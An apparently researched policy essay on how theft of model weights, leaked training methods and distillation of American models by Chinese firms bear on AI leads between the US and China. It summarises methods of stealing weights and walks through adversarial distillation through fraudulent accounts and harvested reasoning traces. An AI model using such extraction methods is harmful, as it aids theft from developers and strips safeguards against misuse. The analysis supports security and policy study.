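# Asymmetric leakage between open and closed national AI ecosystems

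## The argument that expected theft limits an AI lead

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and the American government describes their competition as a race. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that every month counted because the US was only six to nine months ahead. An AI lead in this sense is how many months one country's best system is ahead of its rival's. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts the present American lead at about six and a half months, because the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did that long ago.

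In an AI race between two countries, the leader may neglect safety to stay ahead, and the country behind may launch a preventive strike, a cyber or physical attack to stop its rival's project before it yields a decisive advantage. The cap-on-leads argument holds that espionage reduces both dangers. If each country expects the other to steal its best models, each can expect any lead to be short, and a short lead gives little reason to rush or attack. The argument assumes that theft flows both ways, which may be false. American AI companies sell to customers around the world, hire from many countries and answer to private investors, while China's AI sector has closer ties to the state. If secrets flow mostly from the United States to China, the argument needs to be re-examined.

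### What can leak

Leakage is any unintended transfer of capability to a rival, whether through theft of files or know-how, departing employees who take their knowledge with them, or copying a model from its answers.

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training by repeatedly adjusting them against huge quantities of data. Training is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who takes the file avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which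 he may be able to work out from the file. He can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The weights file runs to terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing it being copied out. Even so, RAND lists 38 methods for stealing weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery, planted job applicants and a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a device. RAND also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It bases that count on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

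Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND report, note that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year from better methods alone. Such knowledge is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it is short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the workshop behind the report thought that even the core idea of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They worried most about staff who say too much at conferences and about human spying generally. Hackers are also a threat,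 and in 2023 one reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies.

Stolen weights can be used immediately but become outdated as newer models appear, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the recipient trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of its own later models markedly more useful. To benefit, the rival must be able to train models, which takes chips, data and good engineers. The advantage ends once other laboratories discover the same idea, which may take weeks or years.

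In distillation, a developer collects another model's outputs and trains its own model on them. This transfers some of the abilities without the weights, and it requires no break-in because the outputs come from the product that the company sells. The recipient gets a cheaper, faster model of its own. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused China-based AI companies of doing this to leading American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that a company may block direct attempts and still have trouble with buyers who collect conversations from third parties.

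### The argument step by step

How much theft limits an AI lead depends on the theft lag, the time between one side building a model and the other stealing it. Suppose the United States would otherwise stay six and a half months ahead of China. If a Chinese intelligence service needs two months to steal each new model, the lead shrinks to two months, provided that China can run what it steals. If the service needs a year, theft doesn't shorten the lead, because Chinese developers would have caught up on their own before the stolen model arrived.

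With that in hand, the argument goes as follows:

1. A rival can steal the leader's model soon after the leader builds it.
2. The stolen copy restores rough parity.
3. Both sides know this.
4. So winning the race is worth less, and losing it costs less.
5. So each side has less reason to race or to attack.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims of fact, and the rest is meant to follow from them. A government deciding whether to fund a crash programme hopes for a period in which it alone holds a decisive technology, and fears one in which only its rival does. Quick theft shortens both periods and so weakens the case for the programme, just as a firm that cannot stop competitors from copying its product has little reason to spend a fortune on being first. A government that expects to hold a copy of its rival's model within weeks also has less to fear from letting the rival finish, and so less reason to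 sabotage the training run or bomb the data centre.

The argument implies that making weights and secrets harder to steal or copy would lengthen the lead a country can expect. That would make winning more attractive to that country and losing more frightening to its rival, so better security might speed up the race. But weak security also gives criminals and terrorists access to dangerous models, so someone who worries mainly about misuse can accept the whole argument and still want better security.

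*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the argument with two extreme cases. If anyone could easily steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a group that wanted to give the result to everybody would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be enormous. The real world lies between these cases, and on this reasoning each improvement in security moves it closer to the second.

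The same post then raises a difficulty for its own reasoning. Its author thinks that state spies almost certainly could steal from the leading laboratories. If so, investors should refuse to fund AGI, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that by March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, which makes the puzzle harder. Part of the answer may be that an intelligence service running a stolen model in secret takes few paying customers away from the company that trained it, though it may wipe out a military edge. If that is right, the argument applies mainly to governments, and a commercial race could continue at full speed even with a very short theft lag.

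### How well American developers can keep a state out

Most evidence on whether a rival can steal the leader's model comes from the American side. RAND grades the protection of model weights in five security levels, by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state services, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

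The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most in a race between states. In the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, a standard state operation takes roughly a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred such operations a year. A top-priority operation may occupy a thousand people for years and cost up to $1 billion.

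In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and thought the missing defences might take about five years to develop. The latest public assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at broadly SL3. It credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with at least one SL4 measure (allowing only approved programs to run) and progress towards another. The assessment is one author's judgement and gives no source for the overall rating, so it deserves some caution. The rating may be too high. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published only in August 2026, sets out 262 controls for reaching that level within six to twelve months, which suggests that RAND thinks some developers have not yet reached it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard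 for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, and names the theft of its models among the reasons.

So a determined state could probably steal from an American developer. It is harder to tell whether it could do so soon, because the levels grade defences by the attackers they can withstand and don't measure the theft lag. An operation that began on the day of a model's release and took a year would finish too late to shorten a lead of six and a half months. But RAND reports that most of the groups behind long-running, sophisticated intrusions stay hidden for years, and an intruder already inside a company's network might take each new model as it appears, which could reduce the theft lag to days.

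*Closing the AI Security Gap* draws its examples from OpenAI and Anthropic and does not assess how well Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba would resist an American intelligence service.

### Where the argument depends on symmetry

That omission matters because a country's motive to race depends on theft in both directions. The United States gains less by winning if China can soon steal from American companies, and it suffers less by losing if American intelligence can soon steal from Chinese ones. The same is true for China with the roles reversed. Premises 1 to 3 must therefore hold for theft in both directions if each country is to gain less by winning and suffer less by losing.

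Suppose the argument's premises hold in one direction only, so that Chinese intelligence services can steal American models quickly but American services cannot do the same to Chinese models. Theft then keeps an American lead short but hardly limits a Chinese lead, which could last if there ever were one. This one-sided cap reduces what the United States has to gain from winning and what China has to fear from losing, but not what China has to gain or what the United States has to fear. The conclusion that both sides will calm down no longer follows from the premises, though it might still be true for another reason.

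"Asymmetric" can mean several things here, which should be kept separate. The most obvious asymmetry is in who can steal. This depends on how good each country's spies are and on how freely people, data, money and customers move into and out of each country's AI sector, which is what makes an ecosystem open or closed. Openness in this sense is separate from whether companies publish their models. 80,000 Hours points out that most of China's leading AI companies release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone may download. The best-known American laboratories keep theirs private. A country with a closed ecosystem can therefore still give away its finished models. Nobody needs to steal those, so the asymmetry in access concerns the unreleased models and methods that developers hold back.

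The United States and China also differ in their ability to run a stolen model or learn from a stolen method. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Suppose a country with a fifth of the leader's chips steals a model good enough to do most AI research. If the leader needs four months to build the next model and progress depends on chips alone, the thief needs twenty, even though both start with the same model. This difference favours the United States, which could apply a stolen Chinese training method across far more chips than its inventors had. China might therefore be better at stealing AI technology but gain less from each theft.

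Lastly, the countries may differ in how much each knows about what the other has. A government acts on what it believes about its lead, and it can easily be wrong. If it has not noticed a theft, it will go on valuing a lead it no longer has. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

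A country that cannot steal from its rival also cannot see how far ahead the rival is. Suppose the two are level, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. If that possibility is frightening enough, each spends more to be safe, notices the other's spending, and spends more again. Spying can break this spiral, much as counting warheads can steady a nuclear rivalry. The comparison is imperfect, because counting a rival's warheads does not add to one's own arsenal, while stealing a model provides both information and capability. Spying can also provide information alone. For example, an informant's report on a rival's test results could reassure his government without giving it the model's weights or shortening the rival's lead.

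## Four views of which way AI secrets flow

Hardly anyone disputes that American AI leaks to China. People disagree about why it does, whether Chinese AI also leaks to the United States, and how much either country can do with what it gets. There are four main views. The openness view is that American AI leaks to China because American companies are easier to penetrate. The leadership view is that the country that is behind takes from the country that is ahead, no matter how good the leader's security is. The two-way view is that both countries steal, but theft in one direction is hard to see from public information. The limited-use view is that leaked material doesn't help the recipient enough to close the gap. These views answer different questions, so one person can hold more than one, and several well-known writers do.

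### The openness view

*Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (Goldsmith and Russell, 2018) makes the most general case for the openness view. Jack Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell (not the AI researcher) was a British official on loan there. They argue that widely admired features of American society, such as privacy, the rule of law and lightly regulated markets, become weaknesses once secrets are stored on computers that people anywhere in the world can try to reach.

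American law limits what the government may do on private networks, even to stop foreign intruders. The Chinese government can access nearly all domestic communications, forbids anonymity and can order immediate shutdowns. American regulators also rarely penalise companies for insecure software or lost data, so each company decides how much security it can afford. *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* (Neuberger, 2025) uses this contrast to explain how hackers thought to work for the Chinese government got deep into American telephone networks.

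Goldsmith and Russell also think that the two governments differ in how they can use stolen trade secrets. A Chinese agency can pass them to a company that the state owns or wants to help. The United States has a policy against stealing trade secrets for its companies, and would struggle to share them out fairly if it did. If it took Alibaba's payment technology, for example, it would have to decide whether Apple, Google or Amazon should get it. It therefore cannot retaliate in kind, and its dependence on computers makes it wary of retaliating in other ways. After Iranian cyberattacks on American banks in 2012, officials prepared a counterattack but dropped it because the Treasury secretary argued that the banks could not withstand another round of attacks.

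The problem of sharing stolen technology with companies may matter less for AI than for payment technology, because an American intelligence agency could use a stolen Chinese model itself without giving it to any company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the openness view to AI developers in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks that algorithmic secrets need strong protection years before weights do, because American companies are already inventing the methods that will lead to AGI. He estimates that those methods will be worth at least as much to China as ten times the computing power. He argues that American export controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, perhaps triple the cost of computing for Chinese developers, while American companies leak methods that cancel out that advantage.

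When Aschenbrenner wrote, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, companies did almost no background checks, and researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties. He explains this as a tragedy of the commons. If strict security slows a company's research by 10 percent, the company loses ground to its American competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The country would still do better to move at 90 percent speed and keep its discoveries secret than to move at full speed and let them all leak.

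He also thinks companies could protect their methods if they tried. Some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people at an AI company need to know in detail how a particular breakthrough works. Protecting AGI weights from an all-out Chinese effort to steal them would be harder, and would more or less require a government project. In June 2024 he predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but it is hard to say whether he was right, because a successful theft could stay secret.

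Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, go further and write that all the frontier labs, the American companies with the most advanced models, are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They base this on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable property, and said managers left them unfixed for months. A former senior intelligence official said China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to its university students.

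Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and the published version is partly redacted. Harris and Harris cite public cases, including a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets. These cases show that Chinese spies and insiders have targeted particular companies and sometimes succeeded. For the claim about every leading company, they rely mainly on one former defence official's assessment and on the inference that, because the secrets are easy to steal, China should be presumed to have them. They admit they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received them. The presumption is wise when designing defences, but it is weak evidence of what China holds.

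Not all later warnings add independent evidence, either. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that commercial companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state, and takes much of his support from Harris and Harris. He also compares the labs' security to Swiss cheese, in the same words that Aschenbrenner quoted from the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen went on to say that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but he called this an assumption.

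Heiding and Inglis (2026), in *America's Endangered AI*, rely more on past thefts, citing a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. They argue that Silicon Valley has left its AI exposed by putting speed before security, and warn that if this continues, China will triumph through American inventions. However, the catalogue covers only Chinese operations, so it cannot show that theft runs one way.

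Unlike the other views, the openness view predicts that China would keep most of its secrets even if it led, because ease of access determines the flow. The United States would then have trouble catching up through theft.

### The leadership view

The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) presents the theft of AI as a familiar Chinese strategy: steal, subsidise domestic producers, block foreign competitors and flood the world market. Some historians see such theft as a familiar strategy of countries that are behind. *Trade Secrets* (Ben-Atar, 2004) recounts how the leaders of the young United States supported the piracy of European technology. By the mid-nineteenth century the country was a major exporter of technology, and it became the world's foremost advocate of intellectual property law. Fox Business' *US to China* quotes Peter Andreas, a professor at Brown University,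 who sums up America's present message to China as "Do as I say, not as I did".

This explanation does not depend on either country's political system. A country that is behind can gain a great deal from theft and has few secrets of its own to lose. As it catches up, it acquires secrets worth protecting and begins to want thieves punished. In *Spy vs. Spy*, Surowiecki (2014) describes economic espionage as something developing countries do. He notes that Britain's strict controls, which banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, did not keep its textile technology from the Americans.

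Goldsmith and Russell accept part of this. They thought American companies had more to lose in 2018, partly because those companies owned more of the secrets worth stealing. They also noted that Chinese companies had moved ahead in mobile payments, and allowed that digital theft might become less of a problem over time. They did not expect the same of the weaknesses that arise from American law and light regulation. Their essay therefore supports the leadership view on the present direction of theft and the openness view on how long it will last.

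A country can also lead in one technique while its best models trail. Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three simple methods that together made its use of computing power more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published those methods, so nobody had to steal them. But if the leadership view is right, Americans should already be trying to take whatever Chinese developers do better and keep secret.

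The leadership view predicts that if China took the overall lead, most of the theft would reverse direction, and Americans would try to steal from Chinese companies no matter how closed those companies were. The openness view predicts the opposite.

### The two-way view

The two-way view starts from the premise that any computer network is hard to defend. In *Jack Goldsmith II*, an interview on Conversations with Bill Kristol, Goldsmith said that attackers have an advantage no one has yet been able to reverse. That should hold for DeepSeek's network as well as OpenAI's. According to Goldsmith and Russell, the United States also spends far more on cyber operations than other countries. They quote President Obama's 2016 claim that it had more capacity than anyone else in both attack and defence. It would be surprising if agencies with that much money and skill could not get into a Chinese AI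 company's network.

Some strategists assume that each side can reach the other's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. For that to work in both directions, American and Chinese agencies must each be able to find and disrupt the other country's projects. The published arguments deal more with China's access. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that American security probably cannot prevent China from tracking technical developments inside American projects. Tracking or disrupting a project is easier than copying its model, so mutual deterrence could exist without theft in both directions.

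In discussing government transparency, Goldsmith and Russell offer a possible reason why the public hears so much more about theft by China than by the United States. They assume that other countries suffer losses comparable to America's, and describe the United States as the world leader in admitting them. Its press and congressional committees would often expose a breach anyway, and a democratic government has to tell citizens when it has lost their data. The Chinese government does not face the same pressures. If they are right, the public record would look one-sided even if each country stole equally from the other.

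The Chinese government accuses the United States of hacking, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. Western commentators disagree about what American spies take. *The Spies Who Loved Me (And My Trade Secrets)* (2013), an article by the law firm Orrick, calls it naive to think of the United States as only a target, and mentions reports that the country may engage in industrial espionage. *China's Economic Espionage* (2012) claims that Washington spies on China but "does not steal technology".

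The distinction between spying and stealing technology may not hold for AI. American policy forbids stealing trade secrets to benefit American companies but allows spying for national security. An agency that wanted to know what a Chinese model could do for the Chinese military might copy the weights to test them. The United States would then have the model, even though the agency had followed the policy.

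If the two-way view is right, a leaked document or a defector should eventually reveal that American agencies had deep access to Chinese developers while those developers were still behind. Good evidence that the agencies had tried hard and mostly failed would strengthen the openness view.

### The limited-use view

People who hold the limited-use view doubt that stolen technology lets a country catch up, so they can stay neutral about who steals more. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that military technology has become so complex that advanced weapons are harder to imitate than they used to be, despite globalisation and better communications. It uses the examples of the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and China's efforts to copy American stealth fighters. Robert Farley writes on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money that states behave as if industrial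 espionage were important, but that scholars have struggled to show much effect.

A recipient country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and prior research needed to use outside technology. In AI, this includes chips, continuing research of its own, and engineers with tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down.

Leading defenders of the openness view concede some of this. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not help China much. Harris and Harris point out that a model can often perform better with more computing power per task. A country with more chips could therefore keep an overall lead even if its rival had the same weights.

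The comparison with weapons is imperfect, though, because stolen weights are a finished product, while someone who steals the plans of a fighter aircraft still has to build it. A shortage of chips also makes the weights of a large model harder to run, but it makes an efficient training method more valuable. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could allow a rival to train leading models ten times more efficiently. An insight like that might be the best thing to steal for a country that cannot buy enough chips.

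Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China steals a model able to do AI research by itself. Such a model could supply much of the expertise its recipient would otherwise lack. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* raises the similar possibility that stolen internal models could speed up Chinese research enough to bring long-term parity. A defender of the limited-use view can reply that automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. That reply would be weaker if China had plenty of chips.

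If the limited-use view is right, even a large theft should leave the gap between the countries roughly unchanged, and ending American chip controls should help China more than stolen files would.

### What would tell the views apart

Much of the dispute is about whether American agencies can get into Chinese developers as readily as Chinese agencies can get into American ones. The public record suggests that theft runs one way, but it may be unreliable because the American government discloses many of its losses while the Chinese government hides its own. If theft does run one way, it is still unclear whether American openness or American leadership causes it. Whichever way secrets flow, their effect on a country's lead depends on what the recipient can do with them.

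Which view is right matters for the cap-on-leads argument. If the openness view is right, the cap stays one-sided whoever is ahead. If the leadership view is right, the cap looks one-sided today only because the United States leads, and a Chinese lead would also be short. The two-way view comes closest to the argument's original assumption. If the limited-use view is right, theft hardly limits either country's lead, so theft gives neither country much reason to slow down.

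Most of these writers have not said what they would expect if China took the lead, if American security became excellent or if chip controls ended. The predictions in the table follow from each view taken on its own.

| View | China takes the lead | US security becomes excellent | Chip controls end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | China keeps most of its secrets, and its lead can last | Leakage to China falls sharply | Leakage to China continues, because American companies are as easy to penetrate as before |
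| Leadership | Most theft turns round, towards the US | China keeps trying, and finds other routes | Theft from the US fades as China catches up |
| Two-way | Both sides go on stealing | A determined Chinese effort still gets through, perhaps more slowly | Both sides go on stealing |
| Limited-use | Stolen Chinese material does little to help the US catch up | The gap hardly changes | The gap narrows, and stolen weights become more useful to China |

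## Copying American models through paid access

Distillation has left a fuller public record than other forms of leakage, because a company that sells access to a model can count every request it receives. Most of that record comes from American companies and the American government, but it still allows a rough estimate of how much material has leaked and how much it helped.

### From a prompt to a trained model

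Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects thousands of programming problems and sends them to a stronger American model. It saves the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning traces, which are the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Traces are especially useful because they show how to reach an answer. Many American developers hide them for that reason, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

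Next the developer removes duplicates and mistakes from the collection. For code, this can include running each program to see whether it works. The developer then trains its own model on what is left, adjusting the weights until the model produces similar text when given similar problems. This training is called supervised fine-tuning.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one small example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can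 pay for an expensive answer once and keep training on it.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer gives its model hard problems, lets it try each one many times and rewards the successful attempts. An American model can write the problems or grade the attempts, but the model in training (the student) has to learn from its own attempts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American developer of open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. A developer that is short of chips cannot avoid this computation by buying answers.

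Fine-tuning works by imitation, so it is best at passing on what is visible in the text. That includes tone, the layout of an answer, splitting a problem into steps and checking each one, and the way a model uses tools such as web search. Skills that the developer's questions didn't cover are less likely to carry over. The student also learns less from each answer than in the original form of distillation, described in 2015, where it learned the probability that the stronger model (the teacher) gave to every possible next word. Companies don't sell these probabilities, so a copier sees only the words the teacher produced. Lambert adds that answers from a particular teacher sometimes make the student unexpectedly worse, and that working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

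Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found that a student model can pick up general reasoning ability that helps it with subjects the copied exchanges hardly cover, including biology and hacking. The teacher model's safeguards against misuse do not carry over. Anthropic gives no figures for the gain.

### The allegations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying reasoning traces from OpenAI's models around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, Just Security reported. OpenAI traced most such activity to China and a little to Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

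Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to that model.

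In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses. It said that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made their accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). CyberScoop reported that they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They alleged links between particular products and sources,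 for instance that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Caixin Global reported.

Two days later Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column of the table gives daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
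|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The 151 million exchanges overlap in time with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two figures should not be added. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two companies. It said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had secretly set up a business reselling access to American models.

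Anthropic alleges that some of these exchanges were customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, and that the companies presented the answers as their own models' work and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. An employee of a Chinese technology company, who thought he was using DeepSeek, sent Claude the full specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the copying also gave an American company Chinese secrets it had not sought.

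### The replies, and how far to trust the counts

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. An American official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

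DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's claims in October.

Some large American companies also objected to parts of the campaign against distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a joint letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate when the owner of the teacher model permits it, so the disagreement is largely about permission. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that this is why American companies have lobbied instead of suing.

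The counts come from the accusing companies' own records. The web version of SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a think-tank report that generally supports the accusations, describes the counts as "not independently verified". Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models, and three government agencies have endorsed the accusation. It is reasonable to accept that Chinese companies copied on a large scale, though the total for any single company is less certain.

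### How much the copying helps

The number of exchanges shows how much a copier asked, but estimating what it gained takes several more steps, including converting exchanges into tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. On the same assumption, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

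Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, an open American model, and he thinks ten times as many would have been very reasonable. Alibaba's exchanges would amount to 75 to 190 times the number his team used.

But much of that was probably useless for training. In a long coding session, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so a simple total counts the same text many times. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for help with its research and internal software. The estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange may also be too high. The agencies wrote loosely of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests a figure nearer 1,000. At that rate, Alibaba would have collected about 151 billion tokens. If only a tenth of those were usable, it would still have 15 billion, which is somewhat less than the Olmo 3 set but enough for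 a serious round of fine-tuning.

CNAS makes a similar comparison but overstates the difference. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, and says that the February total, even divided among the three accused companies, exceeds this by orders of magnitude. A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 set. Dividing the total equally also overstates DeepSeek's share, because its 150,000 exchanges would come to less than 4 billion tokens. In February, Lambert thought that was too little to matter for DeepSeek's next model, but the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in two weeks of July are about 80 times as many.

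Even with a correct token count, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without it, to measure how much the data improved the student model. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' base models nor their data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The closest thing to a controlled test it cites is Epoch AI's limited work on publicly available distilled models, which found meaningful gains on particular benchmarks. These results show that distillation can work, but not how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from it.

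CNAS therefore relies partly on the inference that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it benefited them. That is probably true, but distillation can benefit a company without making much difference to the gap between the two countries. Answers from an American model cost little compared with a large cluster of chips, so even a modest improvement might justify buying them.

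The size of the American lead over time is hard to interpret too. On SCSP's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation," and the timing also fits poorly with the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. The agencies date the copying from at least late 2024. Copying that began then could have helped with R1 but not with earlier Chinese progress, and the lead widened in the ten months after R1. This doesn't refute the claim, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the lead might have widened further without copying.

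The mix of skills in Chinese models is also weak evidence for or against copying. According to CNAS, they come closest to American models in science, mathematics and programming, and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. Copying might produce that pattern, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but so would a developer with few chips concentrating on commercially useful skills.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wants to stop the practice, but he wrote in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, though their makers can sell them more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Lambert thinks distillation can greatly improve a skill that a developer has not yet built its own way to train. But he doubts that it is crucial to the abilities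 of Chinese models, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

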